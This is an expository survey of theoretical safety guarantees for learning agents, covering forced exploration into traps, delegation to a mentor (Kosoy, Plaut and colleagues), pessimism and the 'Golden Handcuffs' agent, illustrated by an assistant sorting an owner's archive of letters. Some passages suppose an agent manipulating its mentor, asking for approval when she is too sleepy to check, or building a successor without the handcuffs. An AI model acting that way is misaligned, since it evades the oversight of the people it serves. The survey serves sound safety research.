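The central step is a lemma called "Try Everything". Suppose the assistant has purged a folder of letters three times, the owner was furious each time, and the assistant never does it again despite endless opportunities. A computer program could generate an environment that is identical to the real one until a fourth purge, which then brings maximal reward forever. That environment therefore belongs to the class in which the assistant is guaranteed to become optimal. Without a fourth purge, the assistant never finds out which environment it is in, and in the generated one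 it would stay well below the best available value forever, which contradicts the guarantee. It therefore has to purge a fourth time, and the same argument then applies to the fifth.

Suppose that some recognisable situation keeps recurring, and that a certain sequence of actions taken there causes an event with probability at least ε. A strongly optimal agent tries that sequence infinitely often. The chance that the event has not happened after *n* separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)^n, which goes to zero as *n* grows. Therefore, with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning that such opportunities stop recurring. For a weakly optimal agent, the conclusion covers only opportunities that recur with a steady frequency.

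If the event is the agent's own destruction, Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world can normally destroy itself. In the archive, the second outcome may be welcome. If the event is "the letters are deleted", it becomes inaccessible when the owner moves the letters to a drive that the assistant can't write to, and the theorem gives her a good reason to do that early.

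Researchers already knew that agents designed for low regret fall into traps when traps exist. Asymptotic optimality is a weaker requirement, because the agent only has to do as well as it can from its current situation, so a negative result about it is stronger. Catt writes that an asymptotically optimal agent will eventually be incapacitated and "essentially it will die", but this summary omits the assumption behind the result and the alternative it allows.

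The theorem doesn't establish when the harm will occur, and it doesn't apply to an assistant that can rule out the imagined environments. An assistant that considers only 1,024 rules for sorting folders has no reason to test whether the fourth purge brings an enormous reward. Cohen and colleagues reply that the real world is not a small, fully observable system, and they expect the difficulty to remain as AI advances. That is a fair argument against aiming for asymptotic optimality in all environments. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, and accepted that he might be missing something wonderful.

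*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) shows that if the environment lets the agent recover from its mistakes, asymptotic optimality implies sublinear regret, given some minor conditions on discounting. Thompson sampling achieves sublinear regret under these conditions. A recycle bin that keeps every file forever would give the archive roughly this recoverability, at least for deletions.

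### Too many guesses

An agent can also cause a catastrophe without exploring. Plaut and colleagues study an agent that never observes how risky its actions were and can learn only by asking a mentor. They prove that if the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of rounds *T*, the worst-case expected regret approaches 1 as *T* grows. Regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's, so a regret of 1 means that the mentor always avoids catastrophe and the agent never does.

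Their proof divides the situations into many groups. Each group has one safe action and one slightly risky one, and the mentor's answer about one group gives no information about any other. We can put numbers on it:

1. The archive has a million folders of 25,000 kinds, and the assistant may ask 1,000 questions. It gets no advice about at least 24,000 kinds.
2. With two actions and no information, it chooses wrongly for about half of the folders of those kinds, which is about 480,000 folders.
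3. A wrong choice causes a catastrophe with a probability of at most 1 in 50,000, and 1 in 100,000 on average.
4. The wrong choices therefore carry an expected 4.8 catastrophes, and the chance of avoiding all of them is about e^(−4.8), or 0.8 per cent.

Plaut and colleagues assume that an action which is safe in one situation is nearly safe in similar ones. In their proof, each of the agent's mistakes therefore becomes less dangerous as the number of kinds of situation grows, and no single choice looks reckless. But the agent makes enough mistakes to offset the lower danger of each one. The result holds even if the agent knows every future situation in advance.

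This worst-case limit doesn't show that every assistant that asks few questions will fail. The worst case needs a mentor whose rule can keep getting more complex as the archive grows. If the mentor's rule comes from a class simple enough to learn, an assistant can avoid the limit by asking questions.

### What cosmic rays can and can't show

In a 2019 post, *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*, Cohen argues that even ideal value learning can't guarantee complete safety. He supposes an agent that understands exactly what counts as evidence of the values humanity would endorse on reflection. Such an agent could learn almost any utility function from suitable observations, so some sequence of observations would convince it that every human was better off dead. Cosmic rays can flip bits in a computer's memory, so there is a tiny but positive chance that they write that sequence into the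 agent's memory. Nobody can therefore guarantee with probability 1 that the agent is safe for its whole lifetime.

Cohen clarified that he meant only that the probability of disaster is greater than zero, after some readers took him to mean that disaster was certain. He writes that he would accept the risk. If the chance were one in 10^18 a year, it would be about one in 10^15 over a thousand years. One commenter added that an agent with more data should need more false evidence to change its beliefs, so the yearly risk should fall with time. If it falls fast enough, as in the third row of the first table, the total risk stays small forever.

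Cohen thinks the agent would still be asymptotically safe, because the share of flipped bits settles at a very low level that a competent learner can allow for. But asymptotic safety only describes the agent's behavior in the long run, so the agent may still do something irreparable if the unlucky flips come in the first week.

Another commenter objected to the title, because a lack of stronger results doesn't show that none exist, and suggested a *probably approximately correct* (PAC) bound. Under such a bound, the agent is within ε of optimal by time *T*, except with a small probability δ. PAC bounds exist for environments with a limited number of states, but Leike thinks they are probably impossible for the class of all computable environments.

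Unlike asymptotic optimality, a PAC bound gives a time *T* after which the agent is probably close to optimal, but it may not protect the letters, because the agent can do anything before *T*. Leike's version also compares the agent with the best policy from its present position, so an agent already in a trap can satisfy the bound. Sample complexity, a related kind of bound, limits the number of steps on which the agent falls more than ε short of optimal. This is another mistake bound, and the purge could be one of those steps. A further reply pointed to Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning as safe "not just asymptotically", but that method depends on a trusted advisor.

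### Four strengths of guarantee

These results use "safe" and "optimal" for promises of very different strength. For the letters, they come to this:

| Guarantee | What it promises | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Probability 1, for ever | The assistant never destroys them | Nothing |
| High probability over a stated period | It doesn't destroy them in the first *T* folders, except with probability δ | A loss with probability δ, and any loss after *T* |
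| Asymptotic | It eventually does as well as it can from where it is | An early loss, at an unknown time |
| On average | Its loss per folder approaches zero | A loss at any time, if such losses become rare |

The guarantee on average loss implies the asymptotic guarantee, but the converse doesn't hold. If an assistant flattens the scans on the first day, the owner may miss the pencilled notes every day afterwards. The assistant can then meet the asymptotic standard while still losing value at every step compared with the best policy from the beginning.

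Cosmic rays rule out the first guarantee for any real machine, so for irreversible harm the second is the one to aim for. Even a 99 per cent chance of sorting 10,000 folders without an irreparable loss requires an average risk of about one in a million per folder. To confirm that figure by trial with 95 per cent confidence, a tester would have to watch the assistant sort about three million similar folders without such a loss. The owner has only 10,000, so her confidence has to come from something other than the assistant's record, such as a person who already knows which folders to leave alone.

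## Guarantees from handing decisions to a mentor

If the owner knows which folders are precious, the assistant can leave the doubtful ones to her and learn from what she does with them. She is then its *mentor*, and letting her choose the action is called *delegation*. The assistant has to delegate often enough to avoid disaster, but not so often that she ends up sorting the archive herself.

Kosoy's *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) covers the case closest to value learning. The mentor knows how the world works and which reward the agent should pursue, but the agent knows neither, so the setting is a special case of an assistance game. In each round the agent either acts or lets the mentor act. It sees the action the mentor chose but never sees a reward.

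### Deciding when to delegate

Each hypothesis on the agent's list describes how the world responds to actions, what the rewards are, and how a mentor who knew both would behave. In every round, the agent goes through the same steps:

1. It updates the probability of each hypothesis, using everything it has observed, including the mentor's choices.
2. It drops any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a cut-off.
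3. For each action, it estimates how much value it would lose compared with the best action, averaged over the remaining hypotheses.
4. If some action has an expected loss below a threshold, it takes that action. Otherwise it delegates.

If the mentor then does something that would be ruinous under one hypothesis, that hypothesis loses almost all its probability. Without step 2, very improbable hypotheses that predict disaster could keep the agent asking the mentor for a long time. However, step 2 carries a small risk of dropping the true hypothesis.

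Suppose the archive program has three unlabelled buttons. One files the next folder and gives a reward of 1, one does nothing and gives 0, and one wipes the disk, after which every reward is 0. Only the owner knows which button does what, so the assistant has six hypotheses, one for each possible assignment. The owner is careless about wasted time, pressing the filing button 51.6 per cent of the time and the idle one 48.4 per cent, but she almost never wipes the disk.

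If an assistant watches its mentor make 10,000 choices and then always presses the button she pressed most, it has less than a one in a thousand chance of picking the wrong button. Over a million rounds it earns more than 99 per cent of the maximum, while she would earn about 52 per cent on her own. Delegating can therefore produce an agent that performs much better than its mentor, as long as her most frequent choice is the right one.

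### Why delegations grow like t^(2/3)

Kosoy measures losses as a share of the total value over the planning horizon, which is roughly the next *t* rounds. With a horizon of a million rounds, pressing the idle button once loses a millionth of that value, and wiping the disk loses nearly all of it.

The mentor's *rationality parameter* β limits how often she makes mistakes of each size. If action *a* loses a share *L*(*a*), then

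$$\frac{\Pr(a)}{\Pr(\text{her most likely action})}\le e^{-\beta L(a)}.$$

Her most likely action must therefore always be at least as good as any other. With a β of about 63,000, the careless owner is 94 per cent as likely to press the idle button as the filing button, and about $e^{-63{,}000}$ times as likely to press the third button as the filing button.

A comment on Kosoy's post explains where the exponent comes from. Suppose the agent delegates whenever every action has an expected loss above $\beta^{-1}t^{-1/x}$, where we can still choose *x*. It then loses value in two ways:

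- When it acts alone, it loses at most that threshold in each of about *t* rounds, or $\beta^{-1}t^{1-1/x}$ in total.
- When it delegates, the mentor may choose badly. The agent delegates about $t^{2/x}$ times and loses about $1/\beta$ each time, or $\beta^{-1}t^{2/x}$ in total.

The figure of $t^{2/x}$ comes from how much the agent learns from each answer. With a low threshold, it delegates even when the probabilities its hypotheses assign to the mentor's actions differ by only about $t^{-1/x}$. Detecting a difference of that size takes about $t^{2/x}$ observations, just as detecting a coin's bias of one part in a hundred takes around 10,000 tosses. The loss per delegation is small because the mentor's chance of making an error shrinks exponentially with the loss $L$ it causes, and $Le^{-\beta L}$ never exceeds $1/(e\beta)$.

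A lower threshold reduces the loss from acting alone but increases the number of delegations. The total loss and the number of delegations grow at the same rate when $1-1/x=2/x$, so *x* = 3. The agent then delegates about $t^{2/3}$ times, which, ignoring constants, is 10,000 times in a million rounds or a million times in a billion. Its total loss is about $t^{2/3}/\beta$, which vanishes only if β grows faster than $t^{2/3}$.

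The constants are large, however. A follow-up post, *Improved formalism for corruption in DIRL*, gives the full bound. For *N* hypotheses, |*A*| actions and a mentor who stays reliable, the average loss over the hypotheses is at most

$$\left(\frac1t+1+\frac{8|A|^3\ln N}{e(1-e^{-1})^2}\right)\frac{t^{2/3}}{\beta}+\frac{N-1}{t^{1/3}}.$$

The last term accounts for the risk of discarding the true hypothesis. For the three buttons and a mentor with β equal to *t*, the bound falls to 10 per cent only at a horizon of about 48 billion rounds. The theorem shows that the method works eventually, but the bound is too loose to be useful to the owner.

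### How careful the mentor has to be

Kosoy points out that when rewards depend only on the latest action and observation, a mentor who takes the same care over every round's reward has a β proportional to *t*. The theorem requires less than this, so a mentor can become slightly more careless about single rounds as the horizon grows and still meet the requirement.

The requirement on the mentor is much stricter for traps, because a trap removes the same share of the total value however long the horizon is. With a horizon of 1,000 rounds and a β of 100, the mentor's probability of stepping into a trap that loses half of all value must be at most $e^{-50}$, or about one in 5 × 10^21, which is far lower than the rate at which people press the wrong button.

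The mentor's time is less of a problem for the theorem, which Kosoy notes still holds if each delegation carries a penalty. Even if each of 10,000 delegations wiped out a full round's reward, the total penalty over a million rounds would be only 1 per cent of the available reward.

### Corrupt states

A mentor may also become unreliable during the job. Kosoy calls this *corruption* and gives three examples: someone sabotages the channel that carries her choices, the agent manipulates her, or someone else replaces her. If the assistant can ask its questions at three in the morning, when the owner approves every request, her approvals no longer depend on what is in the folder.

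The theorem allows for this under two conditions. Some policy must be able to avoid corruption for much longer than the planning horizon while giving up almost no value. The mentor, while still reliable, must also avoid actions that lead to corruption as strongly as if the agent would act as badly as possible from then on. In the archive, an owner who takes over the controls at noon must almost never choose "ask at three in the morning". The assistant then learns to avoid that option and doesn't have to recognise a corrupt answer.

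Kosoy considers the second condition much too strong, because by the time corruption happens the agent may know enough to notice it and carry on without the mentor. The follow-up post relaxes the condition by calculating from the mentor's behaviour how bad she seems to think each action is, and requiring only that these implied losses eventually add up to at least the true ones. She may therefore underrate losses once she is corrupt, if she sufficiently overrated the losses from the steps that led there. With a horizon of 1,000 rounds, if the sleepy owner underrates every loss by one ten-thousandth of the total value, the losses implied by her earlier reluctance would have to exceed the true ones by up to about a tenth of the total value.

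A commenter noticed that, under the original definition, an event oddly counts as avoidable even if the agent always runs into it, as long as it does no lasting damage. The commenter's example was being hit in the face with a brick before the third round. The same applies to the letters if losing them is painful only once.

### A mentor who only has beliefs

The theorem in effect assumes that the mentor knows the true environment, which Kosoy calls unrealistic. But the mentor needs some knowledge of the environment because of the Heaven or Hell problem.

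Kosoy therefore also considers a mentor who acts on her own beliefs about the world. The agent must assume in its prior that those beliefs are *calibrated*, meaning that things she gives a 60 per cent chance turn out true 60 per cent of the time. The agent then approaches the best result anyone could expect to achieve given her beliefs. If those beliefs include only worlds that an agent could learn without falling into a trap, the agent also approaches the best result in the true world.

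The button permanently changes the value of a day's work from 0.5 to either 1 or 0. If the owner thinks the good outcome has a 60 per cent chance, the assistant learns to press the button. But if she is overconfident and the real chance is 30 per cent, the assistant has learned her overconfidence along with her knowledge, and pressing the button lowers the expected value of a day's work from 0.5 to 0.3.

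### When the agent can see the reward

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, Kosoy's next version, lets the agent observe the reward and considers only environments with a finite number of states. The mentor can then be much worse, because the agent needs her to show which actions are safe but no longer which are good. She must avoid traps and have some positive probability of choosing a nearly optimal action, but she may choose badly most of the time.

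The agent uses Thompson sampling, following one hypothesis at a time, while a separate routine checks whether the recommended actions are safe. If the check is still inconclusive, the agent delegates to the mentor. If the actions turn out to be unsafe, the agent drops the hypothesis. Kosoy published a version of this method in 2019.

The owner only needs to make the best choice occasionally, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose she makes the best choice for a certain kind of folder at least 5 per cent of the time. If the assistant hands her 100 such folders, the chance that she never makes the best choice is at most about 0.6 per cent. The assistant can therefore consider only the choices she has made, and use the visible reward to find the best of them.

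However, assuming that the assistant can see its reward removes most of the value-learning problem. An owner who could correctly score every folder wouldn't need an assistant to infer her preferences. Kosoy allows for corrupt states, in which both the reward and the mentor are unreliable, but requires the mentor to stay out of them while she is still reliable. Kosoy admits that this is still unrealistic for people because it assumes a mentor who can already avoid any catastrophe.

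Plaut and colleagues object instead that the 2019 result assumes finitely many states and hypotheses, and that its regret bound grows in proportion to the number of states. They argue that an agent in the real world never sees exactly the same state twice. If every folder in the archive is a separate state, the bound for 10,000 folders is 10,000 times the bound for one.

### Asking about unfamiliar folders

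In their 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues replace the list of possible worlds with an assumption about similarity. Let μ(*s*, *a*) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action *a* in situation *s*, and let $\pi^m$ be the mentor's fixed rule. They assume that

$$|\mu(s,\pi^m(s))-\mu(s,\pi^m(s'))|\le L\lVert s-s'\rVert.$$

If the agent does in situation *s* what the mentor would do in *s*′, its risk differs from the mentor's risk in *s* by at most *L* times the distance between the two situations. Plaut and colleagues call this *local generalization*.

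The agent runs an ordinary learning algorithm, such as weighted voting, to predict what the mentor would do. Before following the prediction, it looks for the nearest earlier situation in which the mentor chose that action. If that situation is more than ε away from the current one, the agent asks her and does what she does. It also asks at random from time to time so the learning algorithm keeps getting answers.

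The words "that same action" mean that an assistant about to purge a folder from 1983 must have seen the owner purge a similar one. Having seen her keep ten similar folders doesn't count.

Ortega's imitating agent also learns by watching, and there is a limit on how often it departs from the owner's choices but not on how much damage each departure does. The similarity check limits the damage. An agent that uses the check still makes some wrong predictions, but it acts on one only when a nearby example keeps the extra risk to at most *L*ε.

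But the distance has to reflect the differences that matter. If the assistant places an annotated scan close to a plain one, it will purge the annotated scan without asking, because it has seen her purge a plain one. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their agent needs to measure distances perfectly, and that reliably detecting unfamiliar situations is a major unsolved problem.

### From ordinary learning to irreversible harm

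The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues splits the proof into three steps, so that other learning algorithms can replace weighted voting. Suppose the owner's rule comes from a class that some algorithm can learn with at most ten mistakes when it sees every answer.

In the first step, the algorithm receives only some of the answers. If the assistant asks about a random tenth of the folders and learns only from those, its expected number of mistakes grows at most tenfold, to 100.

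The second step adds the similarity check, which limits the risk added by each of the 100 mistakes to at most *L*ε, so the total extra risk is at most 100*L*ε. Asking alone wouldn't guarantee this bound in the worst case described earlier, where the mentor's rule can be arbitrarily complex. Plaut and colleagues assume that the rule could be learned if mistakes weren't dangerous, and they show that the danger then adds no further obstacle in principle.

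The third step covers a world that the agent's actions can permanently change. The agent now has to earn reward as well as avoid disaster, and its regret is how much less total reward it earns than the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. If the agent falls into a trap the mentor would have avoided, the reward it keeps losing for the rest of the period counts toward its regret.

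This step requires no change to the agent. Plaut and colleagues split the agent's regret into the loss from reaching worse situations than the mentor would and the loss from choosing worse actions in the situations it reaches. Each action the agent takes alone leads to nearly the same range of outcomes as the mentor's action would, so the agent stays close to where the mentor would have been. If its total extra risk under the earlier model is at most *R*, its regret after *T* rounds is at most (*T* + 1)*R*. When *R* goes to zero as *T* grows, so does the average regret per round.

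The agent doesn't observe rewards here either, and it needs no hypothesis about the owner's preferences, which affect it only through her actions. It therefore does about as well as she would, whereas Kosoy's agents can do much better than their mentors.

### Settings that depend on the horizon

Plaut and colleagues prove that extra risk goes to zero across agents built for longer and longer jobs, each with settings chosen for its own horizon. An agent built for a longer job is stricter from its first round. The result does not describe one agent becoming safer over time, since an agent's total risk can't fall as it works. Nothing it does later undoes the risk it has already taken.

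Kosoy's agents and mentors also depend on the horizon, because the chance of a trap has to shrink as the horizon grows. A fixed agent with a one in a thousand chance of falling into a trap early on loses, on average, about a thousandth of the available reward, so its total loss grows in proportion to *t*.

For situations described by *n* features, Plaut and colleagues set

$$\varepsilon=T^{-1/(n+1)},\qquad k=T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)},$$

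where *k* is the expected number of random questions. Both the share of rounds with a question and the bound on extra risk then shrink roughly like $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$. This is very slow when there are many features, as they admit. The table ignores constants and logarithms.

| Features | Share of a million folders it asks about | Folders needed before it asks about only 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10^8 |
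| 2 | 10% | 10^12 |
| 10 | 53% | 10^44 |

The bound on risk can be useless at realistic sizes. With two features, *L* = 1 and the rule that takes ten mistakes to learn, a million folders give an ε of 0.01 and at most 100 mistakes. The bound on extra risk is then 1, which rules out nothing. With a trillion folders, the bound is 0.1. The owner could lower the bound to 0.01 for her million folders by reducing ε to 0.0001. But the limit on questions would then exceed the number of folders, so the assistant might ask about all of them.

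An owner who keeps scanning doesn't know her horizon. Plaut and colleagues say that a standard "doubling trick" removes the need to know it, by having the agent plan for a short period, then for one twice as long, and so on. This works for average loss, but it is hard to see how it could make the total risk vanish, because the short first periods have the loosest settings and their risk stays in the total. Starting with a long first period could keep the total small, but still above zero.

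### What each guarantee assumes

| Result | What the agent doesn't know | What the mentor must be | What goes to zero as the horizon grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | The environment and the reward, though the truth is on its list | Most likely to choose a best action, and almost incapable of entering a trap | Share of the best possible value that it loses |
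| The same, with a mentor who has only beliefs | The environment, the reward and her beliefs | Nearly rational given her beliefs, which the agent takes to be calibrated | Shortfall from the best expected result given her beliefs |
| *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* | The environment, though it sees the reward | Able to avoid every trap, and sometimes nearly optimal | Share of the best possible value that it loses |
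| Plaut and colleagues, 2024 | The mentor's rule and the chance of catastrophe | Consistent, with a learnable rule that carries over to similar situations | Extra risk compared with the mentor, and the rate of asking |
| Plaut and colleagues, 2025 | Also how its actions change the world, and the reward | The same | Average reward lost compared with the mentor, and the rate of asking |

The first three results guarantee nearly optimal performance only if the mentor reliably avoids traps. In the second result, she must do so by the standard of her own beliefs. Plaut and colleagues allow the mentor to make dangerous mistakes, but their agent may repeat them. They suggest that it may be better not to build a high-stakes application if it has no mentor who is almost always safe.

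### Can she avoid traps that only the agent creates?

Suppose the assistant merges, renames and compresses 5,000 folders in the owner's archive overnight, and she would have approved each step. In the morning it finds that the index no longer matches the files and asks her whether to rebuild it. Rebuilding would discard the only record of which scans carry her father's notes. She might still approve, because rebuilding sounds harmless and she has never seen an archive in this state.

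In Kosoy's 2017 theorem, the mentor must be nearly rational after every possible history in which she is not already corrupt, including histories she would never have produced herself. This condition is plausible for three buttons whose effects she knows, but it becomes less plausible the more the agent outperforms her, because the agent then spends more time in situations she would rarely have reached.

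The agent in the 2025 paper is better protected because it stays close to the situations the mentor would have reached on her own. But that comparison is with an imaginary owner who made all million decisions herself and remembers them, while the real owner first hears about the index on folder 600,000. The model also assumes that the agent can observe the whole situation and that the mentor's action depends only on that situation, so it cannot represent a difference between what she would do if she understood the archive and what she does after a quick look.

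The number of questions makes this worse. If the assistant asked her about 10 per cent of a million folders and each answer took 30 seconds, she would spend more than 800 hours answering, and she would probably start approving things without looking. Even if the assistant delegated only 10,000 decisions, she would have to meet the standard set earlier for the assistant, about one irreparable error in a million.

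The assistant could make her job easier by keeping a plain-language diary of what it has changed and why, and by handing the decision to her before a change becomes irreversible. She could then refuse any step she doesn't understand. This would help with the index if the diary mentioned that the index held the only record of the notes. But the assistant could only tell her this if it knew that the notes mattered, and she would also have to read a diary of 5,000 changes. It would be safer to let the assistant change only as many folders in a night as she can check in the morning, although she would then get much less help from it.

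## Guarantees from pessimism about unfamiliar situations

The assistant could also limit itself by expecting the worst from anything it has no experience of. A pessimistic assistant would still compress single folders, as the owner does herself. But it would have stopped before the overnight merge that broke her index and left the merge to her, because it couldn't rule out that a mass merge would end badly. Such an agent stays close to what its mentor has done, and nobody has to tell it in advance which actions are dangerous.

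### The worst of the plausible worlds

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent with a list of possible models of the world, each of which predicts what follows from any action. At every step, the agent selects models from most to least probable until their combined probability exceeds β. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across the selected models.

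Suppose nobody has pressed the "consolidate" button, and the assistant assigns 90 per cent probability to a world in which pressing it raises the value of a day's work from 0.5 to 1, and 8 per cent to a world in which pressing it permanently lowers that value to 0. An agent that maximises expected reward presses the button. A pessimist with a β of 0.85 also presses it, because the first world's probability already exceeds β and so it considers only that world. With a β of 0.95, the pessimist considers both worlds, and it does not press the button because the worst result of pressing is 0.

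An agent like this never explores, so it needs a mentor to show it better ways to act. To decide when to defer to her, it randomly samples one model of the world and one model of the mentor from its posterior, then calculates the reward she would get in that world. It lets her act if that reward exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if every policy has a worst-case value of 0.

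Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause an event that has not happened before. The proof uses a modified copy of the true world that is identical until the event happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards. Until then, no evidence can lower the copy's probability relative to the true world's. If β is high enough, the copy stays among the worlds the agent considers, so causing the event always looks worthless to it. Leike and Hutter used similar punishing worlds to show how a bad prior can paralyse an agent, while Cohen and Hutter use them to prove a guarantee.

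The agent may have to be very pessimistic. Suppose its prior assigns the true world a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the doctored copy a thousandth of that. The bound then requires β to be at least 0.99999999 to keep the risk below 1 per cent. If the owner first makes enough decisions herself to raise the true world's probability close to 1, a β of 0.99999 is enough.

This safety result covers the agent's whole life, but the performance result is only asymptotic. The agent's value eventually reaches at least the mentor's, and the probability of asking her falls to zero, but the theorem doesn't bound how long either takes. Cohen and Hutter would have preferred finite bounds. The only ones they knew of for agents in fully general environments were bounds on predicting the results of the agent's own policy. Traps make regret bounds impossible in such environments.

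The agent can still outperform its mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth one half. The agent ends up choosing the better action more than half the time, however pessimistic it is, because neither action is new. Cohen and Hutter expect larger gains in practice because they think people very often miss patterns that are 99 per cent likely to be real, but this argument is informal.

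### Golden handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) gets similar caution from a simpler design. Its agent is AIXI with an override and a wider range of imaginable rewards. Every real reward lies between 0 and 1, but the agent also considers worlds in which the reward drops to −L, where L is a large number the designers choose. After a long run of ordinary rewards, the agent has little to gain from trying anything new and a lot to lose.

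If there is a chance *p* that the reward will be −L from now on, the future is worth at most 1 − (L + 1)*p*. Suppose L is 99 and an assistant's day is worth 0.5. The assistant will refuse to press a button that could raise that value to 1 if pressing it carries more than a 0.5 per cent chance of disaster. If even its best plan carries a 2 per cent chance of disaster, the plan's predicted value is at most −1, and the assistant stops acting on its own judgment.

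At each step *t* when no earlier handover is still running, the agent does the following:

1. If the predicted value of its best plan is −1 or less, a mentor chooses the next action.
2. Whatever the prediction, with probability $t^{-1/3}$ it picks a mentor at random and lets her act for the next $\ln t/(6(1-\gamma))$ steps, where γ is the discount factor.
3. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest expected reward.

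The random handovers let the agent learn good strategies that it would be too pessimistic to try on its own. They become rarer but also longer, and for an agent that plans far ahead they take up a lot of the mentor's time. The table gives the approximate share of steps that random handovers occupy around step *t*.

| Step *t* | Chance of starting a handover | Mentor's share if γ = 0.9 | Mentor's share if γ = 0.99 |
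|---|---|---|---|
| 10^6 | 1% | 19% | 70% |
| 10^9 | 0.1% | 3% | 26% |
| 10^12 | 0.01% | 0.5% | 4% |

With a γ of 0.99, the owner would still be making most of the decisions around the millionth folder.

In return, the agent learns to do about as well as its best mentor. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that, for any small ε, the expected number of times the agent falls short of the best mentor by ε or more in the first *T* steps grows more slowly than $T^{2/3+\varepsilon}$. The guarantee excludes mentors whom the agent almost never picks. The owner could therefore share the mentoring with her sister and a professional archivist, and the assistant would learn to match whichever of them does best from its current position.

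They get a rate, which Cohen and Hutter did not, because they require confidence only about the near future. An agent with a universal prior can need more time than any computable bound to become sure that it will never see a negative reward. It becomes sure much sooner that it won't see one in the next few steps, and discounting makes those steps matter most.

The constants are still enormous. The bound on the sum of squared shortfalls contains the term

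$$\frac{4(L+2)^2}{q^2}\,T^{2/3}\ln\frac1w,$$

where *q* is the probability of picking the mentor in question and *w* is the starting weight of the true world. With a single mentor, L = 99, γ = 0.9 and a generous *w* of 1/1,024, the full bound rules nothing out until about 4 × 10^16 steps.

Like asymptotic optimality, the bound also measures each shortfall starting from the agent's current situation, so it does not count the loss from scans that the assistant has already flattened. The regret bound of Plaut and colleagues includes such losses, but here the safety theorem has to protect against them.

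### Measuring how new a moment is

The safety theorem needs a measure of novelty. Ebtekar and Cohen use *stopping complexity*, the length of the shortest program that reads the history as it unfolds and halts at the present moment.

"Stop when somebody first presses 'consolidate'" is a short rule, so the moment of the first press is very new. A rule for stopping at the 4,817th press must also contain that number, which takes about a dozen more bits. An uneventful moment in the middle of the job, such as the start of work on folder 583,204, may have no shorter description than its number. Oddly, the start of the millionth folder counts as newer than the start of folder 583,204, although nothing special happens there, because "a million" is quick to write.

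Each rule corresponds to a possible world that behaves normally until the rule halts, then gives a reward of −L from then on. When a *k*-bit rule halts, the agent must assign such worlds a probability of at least $2^{-k}$, up to a constant factor. If that probability is at least 2/(L + 1), the predicted value is at most −1 and a mentor takes over. The same calculation applies to a history that ends with an action the agent is only considering, so the agent avoids actions that would complete a simple new event.

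Let *E* be any test that a program can apply to the history, such as "a letter has just been permanently deleted", and let *K*(*E*) be the length in bits of the shortest such program. The theorem's main consequence is that if

$$L\ge 2^{K(E)+C},$$

the optimising policy never triggers *E* before a mentor has done so. The constant *C* depends on the programming language. Unlike Cohen and Hutter's result, this one has no small probability of failure and doesn't depend on how complicated the true world is. The designers needn't know what *E* is, either. They only have to choose an L large enough for events of its complexity.

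That choice is expensive. Ignoring *C*, an event that takes 20 bits to describe needs an L of about a million, and one that takes 30 bits needs a billion. Ebtekar and Cohen show that the expected number of safety handovers over the agent's whole life is at most

$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\ln\frac1w,$$

which is about 6,900 in the example with L = 99 and about 69 million with L at a million. The performance bound suffers more, since it grows with the square of L, and it would now rule nothing out before about 4 × 10^40 steps. These are worst-case limits and a real agent might do far better, but the proofs can't show that it would.

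The owner's behaviour also weakens the protection. Until she purges something, "the first purge" is a simple new event and the assistant leaves it to her. Once she has purged a folder of receipts, a purge is no longer new, and the letters are safe only if L is large enough to cover a more specific rule, such as "the first purge of a folder labelled letters". Repetition weakens the specific rule too. If L is 1,000 times the minimum for some event, the assistant can't cause the event until a mentor has caused it at least 36 times. That seems about right for receipts, but it would be alarming if the owner threw out 36 dull letters and the assistant could then purge her father's.

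### What Ebtekar and Cohen concede

No computer can run the agent exactly. Cohen and Hutter's version, which guards only against events that a program can recognise quickly, would still be very slow. Ebtekar and Cohen hope that neural networks approximate the universal prior well enough to apply the idea with existing training methods. They report no experiments, and say that only experiments can show whether any L gives an acceptable balance between safety and usefulness.

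The agent also can't distinguish good novelty from bad. If making every letter searchable would be a simple new event that no mentor can cause, the assistant won't cause it either. Mentors who were more willing to try new things would help, provided somebody could verify that those mentors were safe.

The guarantee depends on the mentors never causing the bad event themselves, even though each of them takes over a situation that other policies have shaped. Ebtekar and Cohen say this needs study. The owner had the same problem with the broken index, but here the assistant calls her earlier, when the first simple new event is about to happen.

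They also point out that the optimising part of the agent plans as if no mentor would ever take over. This removes a motive to resist the handover. But the agent might build a successor that lacks the handcuffs, and a mentor who then takes control of the original may be unable to stop the successor.

### Copying her, and asking when the copies disagree

An assistant that only imitates the owner doesn't need a reward. Most theory about imitation assumes that the world resets, so a learner can start again after a serious mistake. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) drops that assumption. The imitator in the paper keeps a posterior over models of the demonstrator. It gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any model that is still reasonably probable, and with the remaining probability it asks the demonstrator what to do.

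Suppose the three remaining models give probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 that the owner would keep a folder. The assistant keeps the folder with probability 0.6, purges it with probability 0.1 and asks her with probability 0.3. If one model implied that she would never purge it, the assistant couldn't purge it without asking her.

Cohen and colleagues tested this in a simulated travel agency, where the demonstrator picks restaurants for three clients. A client leaves once the evidence is 100 to 1 that someone is ignoring their tastes. The imitator started with about half a million models. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked the demonstrator an average of about 487 times per run, or on roughly 4 per cent of restaurant requests. No client left.

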